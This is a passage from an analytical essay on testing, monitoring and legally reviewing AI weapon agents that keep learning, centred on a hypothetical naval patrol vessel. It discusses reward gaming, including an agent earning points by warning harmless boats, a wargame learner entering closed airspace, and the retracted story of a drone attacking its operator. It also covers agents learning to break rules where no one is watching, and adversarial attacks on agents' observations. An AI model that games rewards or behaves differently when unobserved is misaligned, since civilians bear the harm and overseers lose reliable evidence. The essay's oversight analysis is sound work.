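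A more direct check is whether the coalition had recorded the deaths in the sample. Khan said in an interview for *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), by Airwars, a London organisation that monitors civilian harm, that the coalition had acknowledged none of the 21.

Later counts from Yemen are more mixed. The United States carried out more than 1,000 strikes there in seven weeks of 2025, and the Department of War accepts that three incidents killed 153 civilians. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) counts at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents. The Yemeni group Mwatana for Human Rights counted 208 deaths in the same campaign, after visiting several sites and conducting 59 interviews for Costs of War's *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026). The table also includes an older Airwars estimate for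 Iraq that Khan and Gopal quote.

| What was counted | Official figure | Independent figure | Official as a share of independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq: strikes that killed civilians | 1 in 157 | 1 in 5 | 3% |
| Iraq: civilian deaths, 2014–2017 | 466 | Up to 3,000 | 16% or more |
| Yemen, 2025: civilian deaths | 153 | 208 to at least 224 | 68–74% |
| Yemen, 2025: incidents with civilian deaths | 3 | At least 30 | 10% or less |

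The last row matters most for a learning agent because the agent learns from decisions, and each incident reflects at least one decision. Two very large strikes account for 148 of the 153 official deaths in Yemen. Subtracting the official toll from Airwars' total leaves about 70 deaths for the 27 incidents missing from the official count, so those incidents were mostly small. The patrol vessel's mistakes would probably be small too, such as an attack on a boat with three people aboard.

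The independent counts may also contain errors. The Department of War points out that outside groups lack its planning data and intelligence, and that their information can be incomplete or inaccurate. But the department itself relies on outside reports. Airwars had referred all three accepted Yemen incidents to the military, and McNerney and colleagues cite a Joint Staff review which found that external sources had reported 58% of the civilian casualties that the department identified from 2015 to 2017.

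### What a measured limit permits

Suppose people record a share *q* of all violations, and training holds the agent's recorded violation rate to a limit *d*. If *v* is the true rate, then

$$q\,v\le d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v\le\frac{d}{q}.$$

If people record only one violation in ten, a 1% limit on recorded violations permits a true violation rate of 10%. This can happen even when the learning algorithm works perfectly, because the theorems about it cover only recorded violations.

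The Yemen incidents suggest that one in ten is a realistic value, but an attack can kill civilians without breaking a rule, and vice versa. No published count gives *q* for breaches of rules of engagement.

The formula also assumes that every violation is equally likely to be recorded. If witnesses report 90% of violations near the coast but only 5% in open water, the average penalty for a violation is 18 times as large near the coast. The agent will learn to avoid violations mainly where people can see them. Even with a separate 1% limit on recorded violations in open water, it could break the rules in 20% of its encounters there.

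Designers could compensate by tightening the limit from *d* to *qd*, which in the first example means from 1% to 0.1%. This works only if they know *q* and it stays the same. Learning would also be slow, because an agent exactly at the new limit would produce one recorded violation in 1,000 encounters. Setting the limit to zero would not solve the problem either, because any number of violations could still go unrecorded.

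### Raising the number without getting the result

Even complete records would mislead the agent if they measured the wrong thing. This is reward misspecification, in which the reward differs from the result its designers want and the agent increases the reward at the expense of that result. Suppose the patrol vessel's agent earns a point whenever a craft turns away after a warning. Harmless craft, such as fishing boats, turn away most readily, so the agent could earn many points by warning them without making the convoy any safer.

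In a recent documented case, the unconstrained learner in the CONCORD wargame flew through closed airspace because its reward did not penalise doing so. Its designers could see this because the simulator recorded every route.

A much more famous example never happened. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying targets and attacked its own operator for getting in the way. News media around the world reported this as a real test result. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, Hamilton then admitted he had misspoken. The story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and he added that "we've never run that experiment". The War Zone reports that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, even in simulation.

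The story therefore provides no evidence about how often such behaviour occurs. It does illustrate the real design mistake of rewarding an agent for attacks and treating a refusal of permission only as lost points. Adding a penalty for harming the operator would still leave the agent with a reason to get around refusals by other means. Designers can remove much of that reason by not rewarding the use of force itself.

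### Opponents who manipulate what the agent sees and learns

An opponent can try to mislead the agent about the present situation. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023), from Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory, tested how much damage this can do. They adapted the strategy game StarCraft II to represent two battles. In one, the agent's forces had to cross a dry riverbed and attack, and in the other they defended a base. The researchers trained agents with two standard learning algorithms, then altered the trained agents' observations and recorded the results of 100 simulated battles at each level of alteration.

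In most cases the median reward fell steeply even when the alterations were tiny. The attacking agent sent its troops to parts of the map with no enemy. Its aircraft, which it needed to win, finished with an average of 2% of their health. In the defensive battle, the agent's forces retreated from the enemy instead of pursuing it.

One attacking agent was much less affected, but it was poorly trained and scored lower than the others when nobody interfered. The researchers found a similar pattern when they stopped another agent's training early. Both agents chose nearly the same actions whether or not the observations had changed. Testers should therefore be careful about treating steady behaviour as a sign of robustness, because an agent that hardly responds to its surroundings is also steady.

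The results show what a very well-informed opponent could do. The simulated attacker had full access to the agent's network and could alter the agent's observations, and few real opponents would have both abilities. The reward counted only terrain and destroyed units on each side, so the study did not measure whether manipulated agents would harm civilians. Dabholkar and colleagues recommend detecting altered observations and including them in training. Neither measure would help if the sensors accurately observed a scene that the opponent had staged.

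Their agents had finished learning, so each new battle started from the same policy. If an agent keeps learning, a deception can also affect how it acts in later encounters. For example, if 200 boats of a certain type have passed the patrol vessel without attacking, the agent estimates a 0.5% chance that the next one will attack, using the textbook update from the first section. If an opponent then makes five attacks with boats of that type, the estimate rises to 2.9%. This is still far below a 99% threshold for force, but the agent may start to warn real fishermen earlier and ask for permission to attack them more often.

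The update is reasonable in one sense, because boats of that type have become more dangerous. But the opponent chose the evidence behind it, and innocent crews suffer the consequences.

An opponent who knows the rules can also exploit them without deceiving anyone, for example by waiting inside the protected zone. Human crews have the same problem, but a fleet that shares one policy is more exposed, because a weakness found in one vessel exists in all of them. If the agent learns to close such gaps by itself, it may start treating protected places and people as more likely threats. The people who write the rules should therefore decide how to respond.

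### What better feedback costs

Independent investigation addresses under-recording most directly. If investigators examine a random sample of uses of force, they can estimate the true violation rate without knowing *q* and discover which kinds of error are missing from the records. But the work is slow, and often dangerous or impossible while fighting continues. Khan and Gopal's reporting took 18 months, and they could reach the sites only after ISIS had lost control of them.

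Feedback about civilian harm also needs staff and political support. The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025 and scrapped a database of civilian harm, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Officials told Turse that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents. By August 2026 the department was considering restoring part of the wider programme, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026). A learning agent that relied on these investigators would have lost most of its feedback about civilian harm in a year, but would have kept receiving its rewards as usual.

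Delaying updates gives late reports time to arrive. If engineers wait six months before training on a voyage's records, they avoid treating many unresolved attacks as successes, but the agent keeps any faults it has in the meantime. Six months would also have been too short for the Razzo family's case and the 15 open incidents in Yemen, and no delay helps with harm that nobody ever reports. Training only on closed cases may also overrepresent simple incidents, because those are usually the quickest to resolve.

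People, rather than software, can label the outcomes. A trained reviewer may notice that a supposed weapon is a fishing pole, but reviewing thousands of encounters takes a lot of skilled labour. Reviewers can also repeat the original mistake. Military documents obtained by The New York Times repeatedly refer to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as support for an existing belief. In one example, observers assumed that people rushing to a bombed site were ISIS fighters, when they were civilians trying to rescue the victims.

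Reviewers should therefore label an encounter without seeing the agent's classification, and some should have evidence from outside the vessel, because a second reviewer who watches the same blurred video adds little. Software could speed up the work, and Turse reports that the Pentagon's centre is developing an AI assistant for its assessments. But if such software used the same recognition model as the agent, it would tend to miss the agent's mistakes.

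The last option is to treat unknown outcomes as violations. In Yemen, the three accepted incidents amount to about 0.3% of 1,000 strikes. Adding the 15 unresolved ones raises the rate to 1.8%, and Airwars' 30 incidents would make it 3%. Counting open cases as harmful brings the rate closer to Airwars' figure, but it can't include incidents that never became cases.

A stricter version counts every use of force as a violation until an investigator establishes that it was lawful. As long as investigators never clear an unlawful attack, the recorded rate can't be lower than the true one. But suppose the patrol vessel's agent uses force in 20 of 1,000 encounters, always lawfully, and investigators can't resolve 12 of them. The recorded violation rate is then 1.2%, which exceeds a 1% limit although the true rate is zero. The agent will learn to hold more often, including against real attackers,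 or to use force mainly where investigators can easily establish what happened. The designers can limit this effect by applying the strict count only to force. The agent can still learn from delays and from whether craft respond to its warnings, which the vessel can record without an investigation.

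## How much testing does each update need?

Testers in port can recognise every breach because they know who is aboard each simulated or staged craft. But a test has a limited number of encounters, and an agent that breaks no rules in any of them may still break one in the next encounter.

### Counting clean trials

Suppose a version of the agent breaks a rule in a share *p* of its encounters. The chance that it gets through *n* independent encounters without a breach is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Testers need enough encounters to bring that chance down to 5%:

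$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

If a test of this length finds no violations, we can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below *p*, because a version with a higher rate would pass less than one time in 20. The table assumes three to four seconds per simulated mission, as in the wargame that Bagci and colleagues used, and 20 encounters a day at sea.

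| Violation rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time in the simulator | Time at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 3–4 minutes | 3 days |
| 1% | 299 | 15–20 minutes | 15 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 3 hours | 5 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 25–33 hours | 4 years |

Showing that the violation rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, describe the same difficulty with self-driving cars, where it is impractical to show by road testing alone that the rate of fatal accidents is low enough. No finite test can show that a rate is zero. A million trials without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of 0.0003%, so a hard constraint needs a proof as well as a test.

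A zero-failure test also rejects many good versions. If the limit is 5% and a version's true rate is 1%, it has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a breach. A longer test that tolerates a few breaches is fairer. Testers can then use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the violation rate $\bar p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,\bar p^{\,i}(1-\bar p)^{n-i}=0.05,$$

where *k* is the number of breaches in *n* trials. At a true rate of $\bar p$, the chance of seeing *k* breaches or fewer would be 5%. With no breaches in 200 trials the bound is 1.5%, and with four it is 4.5%. The version with a true rate of 1% has a 95% chance of staying within four. According to Bagci and colleagues, it takes 16 breaches in 200 trials to show that a rate is above 5%, so a result between five and 15 settles nothing.

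The patrol vessel's three rules allow no breaches, so a single breach of any of them should fail the version. Once engineers fix the cause, they have a new version, and the count starts again.

All these numbers depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* lists two of them for tests without failures. The testers must recognise every failure, and each case must be as likely to appear in the test as in real use. If the testers notice only half of the breaches, 299 apparently clean trials rule out a breach rate of 2%, not 1%.

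The trials must also be independent. Suppose testers run 300 encounters in 30 batches of ten, and the encounters in a batch are so alike that the agent passes or fails all ten. The testers effectively have 30 trials, which rule out only failure rates of 9.5% or more. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives more cautious bounds for assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that more tests without a failure can eventually reduce such assessors' confidence, because a very long series without failures may mean that the tests keep repeating an easy case.

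### Why a new version starts from zero

Test results are evidence about the version of the agent that was tested. Retraining changes weights throughout the agent's neural network, so training it for one situation can change what it does in another.

In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) measured this effect in a simple game. They trained agents to cross a frozen lake, a grid of 16 squares, without falling into a hole. They then retrained the agents on a lake with holes in different places and tested them on the first lake again. The retrained agents still chose safely in 88% of the squares where a wrong move was possible, but only 10% of their crossings avoided the holes. Most crossings failed because the agents' usual route passed through the few squares where they now chose unsafely.

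Changes outside the policy can also require new testing. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that evidence of reliability holds for one configuration under stated conditions of use, and that every claim should list the changes that trigger a new assessment. For the patrol vessel, a new camera or recognition model would be such a change. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a better average across a fleet of robots can hide a decline on one type of hardware. A fleet with two types of camera therefore needs evidence for each.

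Some evidence carries over after an update. The proof for an action filter does not depend on the policy, so the guarantees for the zone and permission rules still hold. Evidence for the identification rule may not carry over, because the new policy may request force in cases that the old one avoided, and the sensors may be less accurate in those cases.

In-mission learning is the extreme case. If the agent changes after every encounter, each version exists for only one encounter, and nobody can test it 299 times. Testers could instead evaluate the learning procedure by running 299 simulated missions as trials. The agent would start each mission from the same approved version and learn as it went. The result would cover whatever the agent becomes during a mission of that length in those conditions. It would no longer apply if the vessel kept the learned changes for its next voyage.

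### A lucky pass in twenty updates

Even if engineers test every update properly, the risk accumulates. Suppose 20 successive updates each have a violation rate just above the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of them passes is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

Assuming that every update is bad is pessimistic, but even with only five bad ones, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. Retesting a failed version raises the risk in the same way, since a bad version will eventually pass if the testers keep trying.

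The usual remedy is to make the tests stricter, so that the chances of a wrong pass add up to a fixed total. If engineers know that there will be 20 updates, they can allow each a chance of 0.25%, which raises the test for a 1% limit from 299 to 597 clean trials. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, use a scheme that works for any number of updates. Leaving out a small reserve, update number *r* may use

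$$\delta_r=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 r^2}$$

of a total risk δ. These shares add up to δ however long the series continues. With δ at 5% and a limit of 1%, the first update needs 348 clean trials, the tenth 806 and the twentieth 944. The required number grows slowly enough that a simulator could still test the twentieth update in about an hour. At sea it would take 47 days.

Sun and colleagues generate new test data for every update, because a fixed test loses its value once developers have seen the results. In the extreme case, a version could behave correctly on every stored case and wrongly on all others. They tried the method on AI agents that analyse drug studies and product experiments, while another AI model repeatedly modified the agents. The target false-positive rate was 5%. The rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% without validation, but stayed at or below 4.5% with it. The agents kept 82%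 and 96% of the statistical power that the best valid updates would have given them, so they still improved under the stricter tests. The method's guarantee covers only the simulated conditions.

Testers can also miss a gradual decline if they compare each version only with its predecessor. If each update is allowed to misidentify 0.2 percentage points more craft than the last, ten approved updates can raise the rate from 1% to 3%. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. It occurred consistently in their simulations when a new model had to match only the last approved one. Requiring it to match all earlier approved models kept the decline under control. But testers can rely on this comparison only if conditions stay fairly constant. If conditions change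 often, old data are a poor guide to how the versions will compare next month.

### Reusing the old version's record

Repeating all the testing is wasteful when an update changes very little. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, runs the old and new models on the same inputs and has people check only the cases where their outputs differ, since the models are equally right or wrong wherever they agree. In the paper's tests, this method needed a median of 327 human judgements, compared with 2,906 for checking a random sample. It approved 56% of harmless updates without any human judgements.

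The patrol vessel could use the same idea while the old version is in charge. The new one runs silently alongside it and records what it would have done. If both would take the same action at every step of a mission, the mission has the same result under either. So

$$v_{\text{new}}\le v_{\text{old}}+\rho,$$

where *v* is the share of missions with a breach and ρ is the share in which the versions disagree at least once. If the old version's rate is below 1% and the two disagree in 0.5% of missions, the new version's rate is below 1.5%. Nobody has to find out who was aboard any boat to measure ρ, which avoids the worst problem with feedback from operations.

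The inequality also limits the benefit, since an update that rarely changes an action can't improve the agent much. The disagreements may all be in the fishing ground, so testers should measure them separately for each scenario. Balachandran's own guarantees cover single predictions and assume independent inputs from an unchanging source, an assumption that an opponent at sea would violate.

Bayesian methods reuse evidence by combining it with what assessors already believe. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, combine the old system's record with the assessors' confidence that its replacement is better. A simple version of the argument adds up the assessors' doubts. If they are 95% confident that the old version's violation rate is below 1%, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse, their doubts of 5% and 10%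 add up to 15%, so they can be at least 85% confident that the new version's rate is below 1%. After five such updates without any new tests, that minimum falls to 45%.

Assessors can add new trials to stop this decline, but the result may depend heavily on their starting beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) therefore considers a collection of starting beliefs and reports the worst case.

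The 90% confidence is hard to justify for a learning agent. Engineers who have corrected a known fault in ordinary software can explain why the new version should be better. Engineers rarely have such an explanation for a retrained network, so the confidence must come from tests or from a limit on what the update can change.

### Where simulated tests fall short

Most of this testing has to be done in a simulator, because the fleet cannot wait months for each result. Simulation also lets testers search deliberately for weaknesses. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its simulated trials near the conditions in which a robot policy succeeds only half the time. A policy must then meet five thresholds at once, including no collisions and at least 92% successful grasps. This kind of search finds faults faster than random trials, but it doesn't measure how often they will occur in service, because it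 overrepresents difficult cases. Testers of the patrol vessel's agent would need both targeted and random trials.

The simulator may also omit things. If a share *m* of real encounters is of a kind that it does not contain, and the agent's violation rate in the rest is at most *p*, the true rate can be as high as

$$(1-m)\,p+m.$$

With *p* at 1% and *m* at 2%, that is almost 3%, and further simulated trials can't reduce it below 2%. Nobody knows *m* exactly, but engineers can estimate it by checking how many recorded encounters the simulator can reproduce. They can also stage some encounters at sea with friendly boats and compare the agent's behaviour there with its behaviour in simulation.

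A random test can miss rare situations even if the simulator includes them. A situation that occurs in one of every 1,000 encounters has a 74% chance of not appearing in a test of 299. Missing it hardly affects the average violation rate, but it matters for a per-scenario constraint, which requires a separate test of each scenario. Testing ten scenarios, each with a 1% limit, takes 2,990 clean trials instead of 299.

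Opponents are the hardest to simulate because they react to the agent. Suppose the agent misjudges an approach pattern that makes up 0.01% of ordinary traffic. The fault would probably not appear in thousands of random trials. An opponent who discovers it can use that pattern every time, and the average from the test will then be irrelevant. Asher and colleagues also note that data about a new situation may be scarce, or altered by an adversary, which makes it hard to build a realistic opponent for the simulator.

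### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification can cover rare and hostile cases because it checks every input in a given range. Engineers specify a set of inputs and a forbidden output, and software either proves that no input in the set produces that output or finds one that does. For the patrol vessel, the set could contain every combination of speed and bearing for a craft inside the protected zone, and the forbidden output would be a ranking with force as the highest option.

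One common method calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If two inputs each lie between 0 and 1, their difference lies between −1 and 1. The program passes such ranges through the network layer by layer. If the highest possible score for force is below the lowest possible score for holding, the proof is complete. But the ranges are often too wide. For example, when both inputs are always the same number, their difference is 0, but the calculation still gives −1 to 1. The program can narrow the ranges by splitting the inputs into smaller sets, though the number of sets may grow exponentially.

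Verifying a neural network policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares tools on small networks for tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance and balancing a pole. The networks in ACAS Xu, the best-known of these benchmarks, have only 300 hidden neurons each. Some tools also map all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. An exact map for one collision-avoidance network took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method found 91% of the unsafe region in 13 seconds. On a simulated lunar lander, the approximate method found 75% in 85 seconds.

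| Property | What verification offered in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The policy never ranks force highest for any input in a stated range | Provable for small networks without memory |
| No sequence of decisions leads to a breach | Provable in simple cases with a known model of the surroundings; the bounds loosen as the sequence gets longer |
| The same for a policy with memory, or one built on the transformer design of language models | Largely unsolved |
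| The policy never attacks a fishing boat | Not provable without a mathematical description of every sensor reading that a fishing boat can produce |

Marzari and colleagues also list unknown surroundings and strategic opponents among the open problems. These open problems limit what verification can do for the patrol vessel, whose agent probably needs memory to follow a craft over time. An action filter can already enforce the property in the table that is easiest to verify. Verification is still useful as a second safeguard, because it shows how the policy would behave if the filter failed. But each proof applies to only one set of network parameters, so engineers must repeat the verification after every update.

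Anisimov and colleagues avoid that repetition by proving in advance that many possible updates are safe in the listed situations. Their method, SafeAdapt, starts with a safe policy and computes a range for each parameter. Any network with all its parameters in those ranges will choose safe actions in every listed situation. The agent can then keep learning, and after each step the program moves any parameter that has left its range back to the edge. SafeAdapt builds on *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), which developed such regions of safe parameter values for machine learning models more generally.

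The proof uses a test of the policy's action probabilities. Suppose three actions are safe (hold, warn and ask) and force is not. If the safe actions together have a probability above 75%, force has less than 25% and at least one safe action has more than 25%. An agent that always takes its most probable action will therefore never use force. SafeAdapt checks that this holds in the worst case for the whole region.

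On the first frozen lake, the agents that learned under this restriction chose a safe action in every critical square and never fell into a hole. They did as well as the unrestricted agents on the second lake. With a larger lake of 64 squares, their performance on the new task dropped modestly.

This is the most direct answer so far to the problem of testing an agent that changes at sea, but it works only if there is a finite list of situations and engineers know which actions are unsafe in each. The proof covers only the old task, so if a commander closes a new area, the proof does not guarantee that the agent won't use force there. The permitted region may also contain no policy that performs well in the new conditions.

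### Monitoring and going back

Conditions at sea will eventually differ from those in the tests, however thorough the tests are. Monitoring is meant to detect this, and its value depends on how quickly it does. When Balachandran deliberately introduced harmful updates, the method took a median of 964 inputs to raise an alarm. A single patrol vessel with 20 encounters a day would need 48 days to reach that number. By then, a version that breaks a rule in 1% of encounters would have done so about ten times. Ten vessels that pool their records could get there in five days, but the fleet would still have broken the rule about ten times.

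Such a monitor also needs somebody to judge the outcomes, which may take months. It is faster to watch things the vessel can record immediately, such as the speeds of nearby craft or how often the agent asks for permission to use force. Suppose that in testing it asked in 2% of encounters. An alarm set to go off at seven or more requests in 100 encounters would then go off by chance in about one in 250 blocks of 100 encounters. If a fault or a change in the traffic raises the rate to 8%, the alarm has a 70% chance of going off within the first five days. An alarm doesn't show whether the requests are wrong, but it is a good reason to stop and look.

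The people who approve an update should decide in advance what will trigger a halt, because a crew in the middle of a mission has reasons to carry on. For the patrol vessel, the plan might look like this:

| Trigger | Delay before detection | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The log shows a breach of the zone or permission rule | Seconds | Block force at once and alert the crew |
| The agent meets a type of craft that was not in the tests | One encounter, if the sensors recognise it as new | Block force against that type until engineers have tested it |
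| Requests for force rise well above the tested rate | About five days | Return to the last approved version |
| Reviewers find that the new version makes more errors than the old | Weeks, plus the time to judge outcomes | Return to the last approved version across the fleet |
| Investigators find that an attack was unlawful | Months, or never | Withdraw the agent's permission to request force |

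Blocking the use of force should be automatic, since holding satisfies the three rules and people could die during a delay. Returning to an earlier version can usually wait until a person approves it. In *RoboLineage* (2026), a system for managing updates to robot policies, each version's release record lists the version to return to, and an operator must confirm the change. Once confirmed, the switch could take seconds if the old version is already on the vessel.

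The crew must restore everything that the testers approved together, including the recognition model and any stored lessons, but not the list of rules. If the crew restored last month's list with last month's policy, the list would be missing any areas that commanders have closed since. *Physical AI* recommends checking a robot's calibration and running a physical test after a rollback, before the robot goes back to work.

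Returning to the old version helps only if the update caused the problem. If local boats have changed their behaviour, the old version may handle them even worse than the new one, and the test results for both versions no longer apply. The crew would then have to take over decisions about force until engineers had tested a version for the new conditions.

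## What do law and military policy require of weapons that learn?

An updated agent that passes its tests still needs legal approval before a force may use it. States wrote the main rule on such approvals in the 1970s, assuming that a weapon would not change after its legal review.

### When a learned change makes a weapon new

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty begins while a state is still studying or developing the weapon, means or method. Each state conducts its own reviews, no outside body checks the results, and states rarely publish them. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but its military policy requires legal reviews.

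Reviewers can examine the wounds a new bullet causes, but to review the patrol vessel's agent they would need to know when it requests force and how often it is wrong. Their knowledge of that comes mostly from tests of one version.

Article 36 does not define "new". The Red Cross's 2006 review guide covers weapons that a state modifies after they pass review, so a new gun on an old ship clearly needs a review. A learned change is harder to classify, because its size does not reliably indicate its consequences. In SafeAdapt's frozen-lake tests, retraining made only a few of the agents' choices unsafe, but most of their attempts to cross the lake then failed.

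A strict lawyer could treat every change to the agent's policy as a new weapon. This reading is easy to apply, but an agent that learned at sea would need a review after every encounter. A more common-sense reading counts only changes that affect the weapon's function or effects. However, testing the new version to find out whether its effects have changed is much of the work of a review.

Supporters of learning weapons also argue, third, that the learning procedure is part of the design the reviewers approved, so an agent that learns as intended is still the same weapon, just as a missile is still the same missile when its seeker reacts to a target. This argument is reasonable if the reviewers had evidence about everything the procedure could produce, but poor if they tested only the version first deployed.

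### Freezing, setting limits or reviewing continuously

The simplest proposal is to freeze the policy while it is in use and review every retrained version as a modification, so that lawyers have approved any version that is deployed. Arkin and colleagues came close to this by forbidding most learning during a mission. However, a frozen agent keeps its faults until someone approves a correction.

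A state could instead approve a range of changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass and the events that would end the approval. American regulators already accept such plans for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will validate them and what harm they might do, and can then make them without a new application. The patrol vessel's plan might allow changes to when the agent warns other craft, but end the approval if a new version requested force where the old one would not have. SafeAdapt's permitted parameter ranges are one way to enforce such a limit, though only for situations that engineers have listed.

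Under continuous review, lawyers and testers monitor the weapon throughout its service and can withdraw their approval. This can catch changes in the strait that nobody predicted. But reviewers may discover an unsafe change only after an unlawful attack, and evidence about civilian harm can take months to arrive. Continuous review therefore works better as an addition to advance limits than as a replacement for them.

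### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It also does not require a human to approve each use of force. Gregory Allen's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from the think tank CSIS, quotes an army colonel and a four-star general who both mistakenly thought that the previous version did.

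The directive mostly regulates autonomous weapons through procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Systems that engage only targets an operator has selected are classed as "semi-autonomous" and are exempt from this review. Some autonomous systems are also exempt, such as operator-supervised systems that defend crewed platforms against sudden attacks by striking materiel.

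The patrol vessel's agent is probably semi-autonomous, because a commander decides on each target. It would not need the senior review, but it would still need the legal review and the testing, which the directive requires for both categories. If the commander gave it standing permission for the whole strait, it would probably need the senior review as well.

In a commentary, Allen had asked the department to define how the senior review would treat retraining. No part of the department had attempted the review by then, and Allen warned that requiring a new one for every retrained model could make an already very difficult review impossible to pass. Allen proposed that the officials approve the process for producing new training data and testing updates, and state in advance which new features would require another review.

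The 2023 text did this only in part. A modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, so that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. The directive does not mention retraining and gives no measure of a substantial difference. If engineers retrain the agent on a season of encounters without changing its network's design, officials could disagree about whether the algorithm is new. Whether the agent needs another review would then depend on the scope of the first approval, so the directive allows Allen's solution but does not require it.

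The more specific testing rules require appropriate testing of any changes made after initial operational testing, to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. New or revised "operating states", meaning values that describe the system's status, may need extra tests. If testers take these states to be modes such as searching or awaiting permission, retraining adds no new state, and only the general duty to test changes applies.

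The directive does not expressly ban in-mission learning. But the requirement to test any changes is hard to reconcile with an agent that changes after each encounter, unless the department accepts testing the learning procedure instead of each version.

The directive also requires officials to verify, before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in operations. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The directive lists the duty to conduct legal reviews separately from the requirements this waiver covers.

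For unintended engagements, the directive sets a looser standard than the hard constraints on the patrol vessel. It requires developers to reduce the probability and consequences of these engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives, and it adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. The people who use the weapon must still comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which don't allow a set number of breaches, even though the directive's standard, read alone, resembles a limit on the violation rate.

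The argument over the directive's wording continued in July 2026, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called for an update, arguing that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. This call is not evidence that the directive has been revised.

### The Red Cross and unpredictable weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes compliance with humanitarian law, has urged states since 2015 to agree on limits for autonomous weapons. The first recommendation in its 2021 position, reprinted in ICRC (2022), is to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2026).

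A weapon that learns in use is an obvious candidate for this prohibition, because its future behaviour depends on encounters it has not yet had. The best answer to the ICRC is that a weapon's effects can be predictable even when its choices are not. If a filter confines the patrol vessel's agent to holding and warning, its operators know that it will not sink a boat, even though they cannot predict exactly when it will issue a warning. This argument fails once learning affects the use of force against craft that the sensors may misidentify.

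The ICRC goes further in its more recent *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It asks states to keep requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and that states test them in realistic and varied conditions. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as warships and tanks. That limit would exclude a civilian bus, which can be a military objective while it carries soldiers and a protected object an hour later.

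The same applies to a fishing boat that attackers have borrowed. Under the ICRC's restriction, an autonomous version of the patrol agent could not attack such a boat even if it identified the attackers correctly. This would rule out attacks in the cases where a learned error is most dangerous, but also in some where merchant ships most need protection.

### The learning clause in the UN text

States negotiate about these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular arms. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, is unusual in addressing learning directly. It recommends that states ensure a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including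 through real-time machine learning".

The closed zone and the length of the patrol are surely mission parameters, but the learned weights in the agent's network may not be. Changing those weights can affect which boats the agent asks to attack. On a narrow reading of the term, the agent could therefore change how it judges targets without changing any mission parameter.

The word "significantly" creates a second gap. The *CCW Report* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records concern about the word at a discussion of the text. Some participants also objected that the draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training instead of requiring states to carry them out. Supporters of "significantly" could answer that without it, a human might have to approve every small course correction a weapon makes. A measurable threshold would serve both sides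 better. For example, negotiators could count a change as significant if it leads a weapon to select a target that the approved version would have rejected.

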